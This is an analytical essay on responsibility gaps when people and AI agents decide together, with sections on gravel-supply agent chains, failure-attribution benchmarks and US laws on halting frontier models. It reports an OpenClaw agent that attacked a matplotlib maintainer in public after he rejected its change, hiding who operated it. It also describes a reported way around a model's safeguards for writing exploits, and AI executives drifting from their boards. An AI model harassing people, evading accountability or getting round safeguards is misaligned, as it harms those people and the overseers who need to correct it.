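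The computer scientists Pavel Naumov and Jia Tao used the strict test in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025), and they call an outcome for which nobody passes it a responsibility gap. Writers on AI often use that phrase more narrowly, for harms that follow from a machine's decision. Naumov and Tao's main theorem covers yes-or-no decisions in which people act one after another, each knowing what the others have already done. Such a procedure has no gaps if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship", which means that every path the decision can take includes a point at which one person alone can bring about either result. That person may differ from path to path.

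An open majority vote fails this condition. Suppose that Ana, Bruno and Carla vote aloud, in that order, on whether to halt. If Ana votes yes and Bruno votes no, Carla decides alone and is responsible for the result. If Ana and Bruno both vote no, the motion has failed before Carla speaks, and nobody is responsible for the failure to halt. Ana could not have ensured a halt, because the other two might have outvoted her. Bruno could not have ensured one either, because he would have needed Carla's vote.

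Naumov and Tao remark that university administrators often hand unpopular decisions to a committee. Under their definition, a dean who could have decided either way herself is still responsible for the committee's choice, because she could have prevented it. The same is true of a chief executive who could order a halt but refers the matter to a working group.

With three options, the equivalence does not hold. Suppose a board drops one option and a regulator chooses between the remaining two. The regulator could always have prevented the result, so there is never a responsibility gap, but he cannot impose the option the board dropped.

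A procedure can also make too many people responsible. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, use "diffusion" for any outcome that at least two people could each have prevented. (Psychologists use "diffusion of responsibility" for a feeling.) In their example, Congress passes a bill, the American president vetoes it, and Congress fails to override the veto. The president could have signed the bill and Congress could have overridden the veto, so both are responsible for the bill's failure and each can blame the other.

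They prove that if people act in turn and know what the others have done, any procedure without diffusion is an elected dictatorship. With only two participants, one of them must be the dictator. An elected dictatorship can still have diffusion, as in the veto example, where Congress can secure either result. They mention a majority vote by secret paper ballot as a way to avoid diffusion without a dictator. But under the strict test, with three or more voters, this works only because no single voter could have guaranteed a different result, so no one is responsible.

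*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) shows that the order in which people act can turn a responsibility gap, where no one is responsible, into diffusion, where several people are. In its example, Ann, Bob and Charles enter a dance competition that requires a woman and a man in matching colours. They choose their costumes separately, nobody matches, and the judges disqualify them. No one is responsible, because no one could have guaranteed a match. If Ann chooses first and the men follow, each man could have matched her, so both are responsible for a failure. If the men choose first, Ann can always match one of them, so she alone is responsible for a failure.

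Having members decide in turn does not always make someone responsible. In many American states, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. Suppose the board refuses and the state executes an innocent person. Neither is responsible, because the board could not have guaranteed clemency when the governor might have refused it, and the governor never had the chance to grant it. Having the governor decide first only swaps their roles. Similarly, the two-person rule for launching a missile, an example in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, leaves nobody responsible for a failure to launch.

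Jiang and Naumov recognize a separate sense of responsibility, which is seeing to it that something happens. The board is responsible for the prisoner's death in this sense, because its refusal settled the matter. But no company in the dry region is responsible for an overdraft in this sense, because no single company's pumping is enough to guarantee one.

Jiang and Naumov also prove that it is hard to check a procedure for these faults. When a logical formula describes the procedure compactly, checking for diffusion belongs to the second level of a standard hierarchy of hard problems, whose first level includes NP, and checking for gaps belongs to the third. Unless that hierarchy collapses, which few experts expect, no fast method works for every case. Oddly, checking that a procedure has neither fault is only as hard as checking for diffusion. They add that many interesting procedures have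 neither fault, so the results about elected dictatorships do not cover every way of deciding.

### The Accountability Horizon

In April 2026 came a theorem about groups that include AI agents. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, ask when one can divide responsibility for an outcome among the people and AI agents that produced it. They set four conditions, or axioms:

- **Attributability:** only those whose actions affect an outcome can be responsible for it.
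- **Foreseeability Bound:** nobody's share of responsibility can exceed the probability that she could have given to the outcome when she acted.
- **Non-Vacuity:** at least one participant has a share above some minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 100%.

They then measure how independent each AI agent is. Its executive autonomy is the probability that it acts outside what its supervisor would approve. Its epistemic autonomy is the fraction of the information in its beliefs that the supervisor does not share. Its compound autonomy is the product of the two. In their hospital example, a treatment recommender has an executive autonomy of 0.25 and an epistemic autonomy of 0.70, so its compound autonomy is 0.175.

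The theorem applies only where there is a feedback loop that includes both humans and machines. A physician reviews an AI system's recommendation, for example, and the system adapts to the physician's response. Let *n* be the number of participants in the smallest such loop, and let Λ be the lowest compound autonomy among the AI agents in loops of this kind. The argument has four steps:

1. The loop produces some outcome that only its members affect. By Attributability, only they can be responsible for it.
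2. Each member depends on the choices of an AI agent that she cannot fully predict, so none can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ. By the Foreseeability Bound, no share can be larger than that.
3. The shares therefore add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ).
4. Completeness requires them to add up to 1. This is impossible if Λ is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, the threshold that Tibebu and Shemtaga call the Accountability Horizon.

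Their trading example has ten human traders and compliance officers and eight AI trading agents. The smallest mixed loop has three members, so the threshold is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.667. The lowest compound autonomy is 0.621, so the three members' shares can add up to 3 × 0.379 = 1.137, which is enough to cover all the responsibility. If the agents become more independent and the lowest compound autonomy rises to 0.700, the shares can add up to only 3 × 0.300 = 0.9, and a tenth of the responsibility cannot be assigned to any member.

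The contradiction arises because the Foreseeability Bound limits the shares of responsibility, while Completeness requires them to total 100%. Attributability rules out assigning the remainder to anyone outside the loop. The proof does not use Non-Vacuity, though that condition can lower the threshold. For instance, if someone must bear at least half of the responsibility, the threshold falls to 0.5 however long the loop is.

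So the theorem is only as persuasive as the Foreseeability Bound, which is a strange rule. Suppose a driver runs a red light knowing that she has a 5% chance of hitting somebody, and she does. The rule limits her share of the responsibility to 5%. If nobody else was involved, the other 95% belongs to no one, even though there is no AI system or feedback loop. Most people would hold her fully responsible for taking the risk. Her case is also a problem for Tibebu and Shemtaga's claim that a legitimate division always exists below the threshold, because their proof adds the assumption that the participants' foresight totals at least 100%, and hers is only 5%.

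Sharing responsibility among individuals does not avoid the problem, because Tibebu and Shemtaga's axioms already allow any such division. Their name for their target, "single-locus" accountability, can wrongly suggest that the trouble lies in looking for one culprit. Pooling what the members can foresee does not avoid the problem either, and only raises the threshold at which the impossibility arises. The impossibility disappears if it is enough that the group as a whole caused the outcome. Assigning responsibility to coalitions as well as individuals might also work, but they leave that for later research.

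Adding members to the loop raises the threshold, from 0.5 with two members to 0.9 with ten, because ten people can hold more small shares of responsibility than two can. By this measure a large group of slightly responsible people is a success, but for Thompson it is the problem of many hands.

The theorem is also of little use for analysing a production web. Tibebu and Shemtaga hold that a system without a mixed loop remains governable at any level of autonomy. Companies whose AI systems traded only with one another would have no human in the loop, so they would count as governable even though people had lost all influence over them. Tibebu and Shemtaga's 3,000 computer-generated test cases do not address this problem because, as they acknowledge, the tests check that the model is consistent, not that it describes real systems.

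Naming an overseer can make the shares of responsibility add up, because she can be assigned the remainder. But if she has no effect on the outcome, this violates Attributability and makes her a scapegoat. A person with the power to shut down the loop does affect the outcome, so the proof's first step no longer excludes her, although the Foreseeability Bound would still limit her share.

### Rules for ordering a halt

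The strict test shows what difference that power makes. Suppose an inspector and a minister are the only people who can order all ten companies down to 10 units. The inspector acts first, and the minister knows what he did. Under three possible rules, these are the people who could have secured the opposite result alone:

| Rule | Responsible if there is no halt | Responsible if there is a halt |
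|---|---|---|
| Both must agree to a halt | Nobody, if the inspector refuses; the minister, if only she refuses | Both |
| Either can order a halt | Both | Nobody, if the inspector orders it; the minister, if she does |
| The minister decides | The minister | The minister |

Requiring both to agree leaves a gap in responsibility when the inspector refuses and the water keeps falling. If either can order a halt, both are responsible for not ordering one. That rule has a gap only when the inspector halts the companies, and the gap is mild because he plainly caused the halt. The remaining objection is that each official may wait for the other. Under the last rule, one person is responsible for either result, as Naumov and Tao's theorem for two participants requires.

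Removing the void therefore tends to require that at least one person can order the halt without anyone else's agreement. A second person can hold the same power, but the void returns if the halt requires that person's consent.

This also affects how such an official can be kept in check. If a court or cabinet can cancel her order before it takes effect, a halt again needs two parties to agree, and the gap returns when she declines to act. If she can only be questioned or dismissed afterwards, the decision remains hers. Braham and van Hees object that dictators decide without what others know, but this applies less to an official who settles a single question and can take advice first. Their worry about concentrated power is harder to answer, because an official who can stop ten companies by herself can also stop them for bad reasons.

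## What changes when AI agents make the decisions

Even an official who could stop ten companies by herself would have to find out what they were doing. So far, everyone who might tell her has been human, such as the directors who vote, the operators who run pumps and the clerks who check permits. In an automated company, AI agents would do most of this work. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as buying, contracting or delegating, rather than only giving answers.

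### One purchase order

Suppose a housebuilder in a distant city needs 5,000 tonnes of washed gravel.

1. The housebuilder's planning agent forecasts the need and passes it to a buying agent.
2. The buying agent sends the order to a broker, where a matching agent splits it between two quarries.
3. One quarry is the company in the dry region that Ana, Bruno and Carla direct. Its sales agent accepts within a second and hands the job to a scheduling agent.
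4. The scheduling agent washes the gravel overnight, which takes a hundredth of a unit of groundwater. The quarry stays within its permit.

Nothing malfunctions, and there is a person near every step.

| Person | What she knows | What she can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Housebuilder's purchasing manager | Her own rule: cheapest approved supplier, no sign-off below $200,000 | All such purchases, by changing the rule |
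| Broker's engineer | How the matching agent ranks suppliers | The matching agent, for every customer at once |
| Ana, a director of the quarry | How much the quarry pumped last quarter | The quarry's pumps, if another director votes with her |
| Quarry's night operator | That a pump is running | That pump |
| Clerk at the water office | That the permit is valid | Nothing, while the quarry keeps to its permit |

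The purchasing manager cannot trace the order past the broker, which does not reveal its suppliers. Ana sees the water only as part of a quarterly total, by which time the gravel is already under a house. The night operator can stop her pump, but the scheduling agent will then use another one. If she stops them all, the broker's agent will send the order to a different quarry.

Any of these people could learn more by asking, but a single order for gravel gives them no reason to. Anyone who investigated later would need records from three companies. In *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, Solozobov (2026) argues that this is typical when agents delegate across company boundaries. The decision breaks into pieces, each company holds part of the evidence, and it becomes unclear who was responsible. Solozobov reasons from the structure of such systems and reports no experiment,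 but the gravel order fits the description.

Speed also takes away people's control. In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, Coeckelbergh (2019) gives the examples of high-frequency trading and anti-missile systems. He doubts that it makes sense to call someone a supervisor if she has no time to intervene.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

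*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), the best-known account of the problem, starts from the usual conditions for responsibility, which are knowledge and control. An ordinary machine's operating manual describes what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it can predict the result, meets these conditions and accepts responsibility. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible.

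A machine that keeps learning after its sale upsets this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, an elevator that adapts to office tower traffic leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and she misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times approach the minimum in the long run, but it cannot predict the wait for any particular trip. The elevator learns by trial and error, so some errors are part of its normal operation. With agents, the maker may also hear about a fault only when it is too late to step in.

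Having an expert check every decision would defeat the purpose. Matthias describes a system for diagnosing lung cancer in rural areas that have no experienced pathologist. If a pathologist were there to check it, nobody would need the system. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face harms for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. (Tibebu and Shemtaga's theorem depends on the same link between foresight and responsibility.)

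But Matthias concedes in a footnote that the elevator's manufacturer might still be responsible for selling it without a proper warning. The purchasing manager might be responsible for a similar reason. She could not foresee the order to the quarry, but she chose to let an agent spend up to $200,000 without asking her.

The agents in the gravel chain all behaved as their operators intended, so on Matthias's account the operators are responsible for what the agents did, which was to buy and sell gravel legally. But nobody is responsible for the total that ten companies pump, and that would be true even if none of the agents could learn.

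### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, allow for cases like this. They think that Matthias described only one of at least four responsibility gaps, and that large bureaucracies and companies can produce these gaps without any machine learning.

The gap Matthias described is the culpability gap, in which a harm occurs and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. A moral accountability gap arises when people cannot explain to each other what they did and why, as when a doctor cannot tell a patient the reasons behind an AI diagnosis. If one of the households asked the purchasing manager why she buys gravel from a region that is running out of water, she could not explain either. A public accountability gap is the same problem in government. If a private contractor wrote the water office's permit software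 and will not disclose how it works, the office cannot properly answer questions about its own decisions.

They call the last one the active responsibility gap. People who design or use a technology may not see that they have a duty to prevent the harm it does, or may lack the ability or motivation to carry it out. Their example is a manager at an IT company who sincerely believes that her products' effects on people's privacy or political freedom are not her concern. The broker's engineer may feel the same way about water. This gap matters most for stopping a production web, because the other three concern explaining or judging what has already happened.

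Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against closing one gap and assuming the whole problem is solved. Suppose the three companies kept a perfect shared record of every order. The purchasing manager could then explain where her gravel came from, but the engineer would still think the aquifer was somebody else's job. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would prefer to design people, rules and machines together for "meaningful human control", so that the whole system responds to the relevant human reasons, but they only sketch how to do this.

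### The person nearest the machine

Someone may still get the blame when there is a gap in responsibility. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several well-known accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage of them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, explains Elish's moral crumple zone as a person who takes the blame and so protects the technological system. This is usually the nearest human operator, such as the night operator at the quarry, who may have had little control over what happened.

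In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) found people in a milder version of this position. They interviewed 16 American workers who regularly used AI: six in healthcare, five in finance and five in management. The doctors used AI as an assistant and made the final decisions themselves. In finance, the software approved or refused loans and the bankers had to tell the customers. One banker said, "Even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it." Another had seen two friends in very similar circumstances get opposite answers, and could only tell the one who was refused that he didn't know why. Some bankers thought the software had left out important facts, such as a bankruptcy that followed a medical emergency, but they had few ways to correct it.

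Lee and colleagues call this an accountability-authority asymmetry, in which the worker answers for an outcome that the machine decided. Other researchers found a similar problem in banking, recruitment and biotechnology. In their field study, described in SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), the duty to explain AI decisions tended to turn into pressure to accept them.

The five people in management said more about what a halt would be like. Their AI systems scheduled work or recommended choices, and no one had to justify following the system. One recruiting director said that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". A supply chain analyst complained that colleagues who ignored the system broke everything for everyone else. Stopping a system altogether would depart from its output much more than changing a shift does. The night operator would have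 to account for a late delivery after stopping the pump, but would have nothing to explain after letting it run.

Sixteen interviews cannot show how common any of this is. Each role came from a different line of work, so it is hard to tell whether the bankers' trouble comes from the software's authority or from banking. Lee and colleagues spoke only to workers, not to the executives who chose the systems.

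### Are the gaps new, and do they matter?

Some philosophers think the worry is exaggerated. In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) challenges those he calls responsibility gap pessimists to say more precisely when such gaps occur and to explain why they would be bad. He thinks we need not be very concerned about them. Simpson and Müller, whom Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, had earlier made a similar point about engineering. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable care, and society accepts this as long as the risk is as low as engineers can make it and no one bears an unfair share of it.

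Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that courts know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but nobody has settled what it means for AI. They add that people who can regularly escape blame have less reason to be careful.

Königs's second challenge is hard to meet if responsibility only means blame. If the households received new wells and the pumping fell to 100 units, it would not matter much that nobody had been at fault. But the comparison with accidents works less well for ongoing harm. Engineers can study a collapsed bridge and build the next one better, whereas the aquifer will keep falling until someone acts.

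Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, doubts that the responsibility gap is a separate problem. On this view, it reduces either to the problem of many hands or to the question of whether groups can be responsible agents, depending on how one understands AI's agency.

We can test the first reduction by replacing every agent in the gravel order with a human clerk. Each clerk would know only her own step, and nobody would be responsible for the total. So Llorca Albareda seems right that AI did not create this gap in blame. However, the human chain would employ dozens of people, and any of them might notice that more and more orders were going to a region short of water, and refuse to process them or tell a newspaper. With agents, fewer people are in a position to object. An engineer could program the agents to raise such alarms, but someone would first have to see that as her job.

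The alternative is to hold the chain responsible as a group. This is difficult because the housebuilder, the broker and the quarry have no shared way of making decisions. Coeckelbergh adds that even if we distribute responsibility among everyone involved, we still have to decide how much each gets, often without knowing who contributed what. Software makes this harder, since it may have passed through many developers and organisations before its current use.

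### No One to Blame and the OpenClaw agent

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue in *No One to Blame* that in some arrangements of people, software and institutions, nobody could be accountable, however hard everyone tries. They call this constitutive AI unaccountability. Their view is much more pessimistic than that of earlier researchers, who mostly treated the difficulty of holding anyone accountable for AI as a set of obstacles that better standards and audits could remove.

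They analysed 15 academic papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, and identified 20 conditions that produce it, in nine categories. Several fit the gravel order well. In "recursive diffusion", agents create further agents until the chain grows faster than anyone can trace it. In "nominal responsibility", someone is responsible on paper but has no authority to intervene. One condition came up only in the interviews, and it is an example of the active responsibility gap. People who build or run AI systems are often unaware of the professional standards that apply to them.

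Nguyen and colleagues then turned the conditions into 20 questions and applied them to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers. They relied on its public documentation, a security analysis and a report of an incident in February 2026. In that incident, an OpenClaw agent offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts, and Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer, turned it down. The agent then wrote and published a personal attack on him. Its accounts used a human-seeming identity, and for more than a week nobody could identify its operator. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side.

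They detected 17 of the 20 conditions. That count overstates the problem, because practically every AI system would fail three of the questions: whether the system is a legal person, whether it has the characteristics of a natural person, and whether it can understand and learn from consequences. They also acknowledge that OpenClaw is a single, unusually autonomous case. The three conditions they did not detect may still be present, since they used only public sources.

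Their argument is also more moderate than their title. They mostly describe a failure to put anyone in charge, and they allow that new rules, liability or incentives could in principle remove most of the conditions. The exceptions are conditions that rest on what AI systems lack, such as the ability to experience punishment, and even then the law can hold a human liable.

OpenClaw has no central off switch, and its licence gives everyone a permanent right to use the software. An operator can turn off her own copy, but nobody can turn off every copy.

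### Tracing the agent that caused a failure

If investigators could trace a harm to one agent, they could at least look for the person behind it. Researchers have begun to test how well software can trace harms this way. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) explains that this is hard because a small early error spreads from agent to agent, which obscures where it began.

Software for tracing the cause of a failure is usually tested on Who&When, a benchmark of 184 records of tasks that teams of AI agents failed. For each record, human experts agreed on the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have saved the task. The software has to name that step and the agent that took it. In October 2026, Liao, Zhai and colleagues reported the best results so far on finding the step, in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*.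 Their method works backwards from where the failure appears, tracing which steps relied on which others. It picks at most four suspect steps and uses a language model to judge whether correcting each one would have saved the task.

| Method | Right agent, hand-designed team | Right step, hand-designed team | Right agent, generated teams | Right step, generated teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
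| A language model reads the whole record at once | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| Liao and colleagues | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

The method finds the right agent about 70% of the time and the right step between a third and half of the time. Giving a language model the record works much less well. On the generated teams, it was worse than chance at finding the step, and *Beyond LLM-Based Reasoning* (2026) also notes that random guessing sometimes beats such methods. *DCFA* (2026) adds that existing methods do worse on long records. Accuracy will probably improve, since Liao and colleagues used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, for their main tests, although three newer open-weight models did worse.

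More accurate tracing would help a company find out which of its own agents had made a mistake. It would help less in the gravel chain, where three companies hold the records. It would not help at all in the dry region, because no decisive error exists there. The gravel order succeeded. Even if investigators count the falling aquifer as the failure, the benchmark defines a decisive error by the ordinary test of causation. None of the ten companies' actions meets that test, so a perfect tracing method would find no single step to correct.

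### Would loyal and truthful AI remove the excuse?

Several commenters on Critch's post thought he had misdescribed his own story. In their view, the companies in it harm people because their AI systems do not serve their owners. One asked why a loyal AI chief executive would not explain to the board where things were heading. Shareholders need food and oxygen too, so a loyal system would try to protect both. Another expected loyal advisers to warn the leading governments, which could force a slowdown and have invaded small countries for much weaker reasons than preventing human extinction.

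Suppose each of the ten companies has an AI system that serves its owners and never misleads them. Ana's system would tell her how much the ten companies pump in total and when the wells will fail, so she could no longer say she didn't know. This would be a gain, because in Critch's story the people who could order a halt don't learn that they need one until halting has become ruinous.

But a truthful adviser would also tell Ana that her company is almost certainly not pivotal and that rivals may win its orders. She could still say that someone else would do it, and she would now have a reliable forecast to support that excuse. A loyal adviser would have no reason to tell the water office, and if the shareholders lived far from the wells, serving their interests would mean pumping.

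So the objection works better for Critch's ending, in which the owners die along with everyone else, than for harm that falls on outsiders. Even in the dry region, loyal systems might negotiate a deal. If profits fall in proportion to pumping, a cut from 12 units to 10 would cost each company about $330,000, or $3.3 million in total. The households stand to lose $100 million, so they could afford to pay the companies to cut back. But each company would gain by leaving the cut to the other nine, so somebody would have to enforce the deal, and competition law may forbid rivals to agree on lower output.

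Critch replied that he had this kind of bargaining failure in mind. In his version, a loyal AI chief executive at first checks its decisions with the board. The checks slow the company down, so the board tells it to stop asking. It warns that its decisions will drift from what the board wants, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would slow down. His critic answered that a system is not loyal if it keeps its board content while drifting away from what the board really wants.

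Critch and the critic are partly arguing about a word, but they also disagree, without data on either side, about how much a company loses by looking after people. The critic thought it would lose very little. In the critic's example, everyone else reinvests 99% of their income, one owner reinvests 95%, and wealth grows in proportion to what people reinvest. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, that owner's share has fallen by only about a third. Critch expected the advantage of ignoring human values to be larger early on, and to build up in steps too small to alarm a regulator.

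Whoever is right about the cost, the boards in Critch's version cannot use ignorance as an excuse, because they were warned and chose not to hear any more.

An official with a truthful adviser and the authority to bind all ten companies would meet both of van de Poel and Sand's conditions for a duty to act. If she did nothing, she could not blame her ignorance or her rivals. With the same adviser but no such authority, she could at most ask for it while a halt would still do little harm.

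## What officials, executives and shareholders are required to do

An American agency has only the powers that a legislature has granted it, so its officials cannot give themselves new ones. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Supreme Court wrote that a federal agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress confers power upon it. Company law similarly sets the powers of executives and shareholders. So for each role we can look up what information the holder receives, what she may order, to whom she owes a duty, and what happens to her if she acts or does nothing.

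### Officials

Legislatures mostly divide the work of agencies by sector, with one agency for medicines, another for cars and another for wells. An agency usually deals with one company at a time, by granting a permit, inspecting a site or imposing a fine. The gravel order passes through a builder, a broker and a quarry, so several agencies could each examine one part of it and find nothing wrong.

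An agency that tries to regulate a whole system under such a remit may lose in court. In 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set emission limits for existing power plants on the assumption that the grid would shift from coal towards gas, wind and solar. It had previously based such limits on what an individual plant could do to run more cleanly. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that a change this large needed clear authorisation from Congress. Halting a network of companies across several sectors would be a much bigger step, and an official who relied on a general clause in an older statute would probably lose too.

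California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have recently passed laws about frontier AI models, the largest general-purpose ones. The laws apply to developers that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of the duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million a year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the laws and shows that they are very similar.

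| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | In stages, January 2027 and January 2028 |
| Who receives reports of serious incidents | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Usual deadline for a report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
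| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Power to order a stop | None | None | None |

Large developers must send the officials in the table summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models in internal use, normally every three months in New York and Illinois. The public gets much less information. In California, for example, both these assessments and the incident reports are exempt from the public records law, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025).

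But nobody who receives this information can order a developer to stop. California's penalty clause, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.Law), lets the Attorney General sue only for money. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) works the same way.

PYMNTS reported that an earlier text of New York's RAISE Act let the Attorney General seek an injunction, a court order to do or stop something, and that it set penalties of up to $10 million and $30 million. The governor negotiated a replacement and signed it on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The new enforcement clause lists only penalties, and they are smaller.

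The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay their share of the costs. This resembles a licence, but the statement mostly covers names, addresses and owners, and the Act sets no grounds for rejecting one that is complete and true. A developer that never filed would face a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the minimum revenue at which the rule applies to a company. Illinois has the same clause and daily penalty.

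The closest thing to a duty to stop is one that a developer sets for itself. All three laws penalise a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework, so a developer that had promised to suspend a model at some threshold would break the law if it didn't. But it could rewrite the promise, and in New York and Illinois it would then have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

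These laws would not apply to the dry region in any case. They define catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a "single incident". The model must also have helped to make a weapon, committed something like a crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. The ten companies are lawfully draining an aquifer over 20 years, costing the households $100 million. Even Critch's production web might not qualify, because in it people lose their water and farmland gradually through thousands of ordinary sales.

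New York's Act also preserves a developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the harm. A developer could probably argue this anyway, but it is odd for a safety law to explicitly protect a defence based on the problem of many hands.

Other laws might still allow a halt. The New York and Illinois Acts do not affect existing remedies, and a separate New York statute lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop a business that persistently breaks the law. That power would help against a developer that repeatedly ignored its reporting duties, but not against ten companies that comply with their permits.

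Officials sometimes improvise. Three days after Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in mid-2026, the Commerce Department issued an export control directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it took both models offline for everyone (Maldonado 2026, *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*). The administration had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards that would let the model find software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the workaround was narrow and also worked on other models.

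So the department can use its power over exports to shut down one developer's models within days. If all ten companies in the dry region ran on those models, the shutdown would in effect halt the whole system, at least until they switched to another developer's. But the department acted because of a specific security flaw, and a falling water table would not give it a similar reason to act.

Two House bills of July 2026 would let a cabinet secretary suspend frontier models. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Homeland Security Secretary could order a suspension after a serious incident. Developers would also have to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would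 give the Commerce Secretary a similar power when a catastrophic risk is imminent, but it keeps the states' "single incident" definition of such a risk. Both powers would apply to developers of models, not to the companies that use them.

In mid-September, the Senate had no timetable for voting on any of three AI bills, including a kill-switch bill (Stanciuc, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026). Two weeks later, Congress still looked unlikely to act on the dangers of AI before the November elections (News From The States, *‘Dumbfounds us all’*, 2026). In his executive order of June 2026, the president preferred voluntary cooperation with companies, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

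An official owes the duty to carry out her statute to the public as a whole, so it is hard for any one member of the public to enforce. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners on death row asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using unapproved drugs for lethal injections. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that courts should normally not review a decision not to enforce. A company that is ordered to stop, however, can challenge the order at once. Officials are therefore more likely to be sued for halting a company than for leaving it alone.

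### Executives and boards

Ana and her fellow directors have more power over their company than any official does. Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, where the law puts the board in charge of the business. The board could close the pumps tomorrow. The chief executive could too, unless the board overruled or dismissed her.

The directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, and not to the households. They must take care over decisions and act loyally. Since 1996 they have also had a duty to monitor, which comes from a case about Caremark, a health-care company that paid about $250 million after some of its payments to doctors broke the law. The Delaware court said that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings such problems to their attention. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the state's supreme court described two ways to fail:

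1. The directors never set up any reporting system.
2. They set one up and then consciously ignored what it reported.

Shareholders rarely win such claims, but a few have got past the first stage. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let a case proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose listeria-contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no regular process for hearing about food safety. Boeing's directors settled a similar claim over the 737 MAX crashes for $237.5 million. The money went to Boeing, because in these cases shareholders sue on the company's behalf. The passengers' families had to bring their own claims.

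The duty mainly concerns whether the company is obeying the law. When Citigroup shareholders complained in 2009 that its directors had missed the warning signs about subprime mortgages, the court refused to treat a failure to foresee business risk as a breach. Ana's board would satisfy the duty with a quarterly report that the company had pumped its 12 units and kept to its permit. The Caremark cases don't require her to find out what the other nine companies pump.

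The Illinois law also requires large AI developers to let safety staff raise concerns anonymously, and to share these disclosures with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone a disclosure accuses. A board that ignored a disclosure describing a breach of the law would be close to the second kind of failure. Some financial regulators go further and make named managers personally answerable, though only for their own firm.

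Suppose that Ana learns the regional total anyway and wants to stop. Courts give her room to do so, because under the business judgment rule they don't second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith, on reasonable information and without a personal interest. In 1968 an Illinois court applied this rule to the Chicago Cubs, whose president refused to install floodlights, allegedly because night games would harm the neighbourhood. A shareholder sued, complaining that this cost the club money. He lost, partly because the court thought a decent neighbourhood might be good for the club in the long run.

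The directors therefore need to be able to explain how stopping helps the company. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the two men who controlled Craigslist said they had adopted a takeover defence to keep the site a service to the community. A Delaware court rejected the defence, ruling that because they had chosen to run a company for profit, they could not use its powers for a purpose that did not aim to create value for its shareholders.

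Ana would find it hard to give a reason of that kind, because the pumping is lawful and profitable and the loss falls on other people. She could say that stopping would protect the company's reputation or avoid future lawsuits, but if rivals took its orders, the company would gain little by stopping. A court probably still wouldn't intervene. The greater danger is that shareholders would replace the board, or sell to a buyer who offered a better price and restarted the pumps.

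Delaware also lets companies incorporate as public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Anthropic is one, which makes its six-week delay easier to defend. But only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balance, so the households would still depend on the directors' good will.

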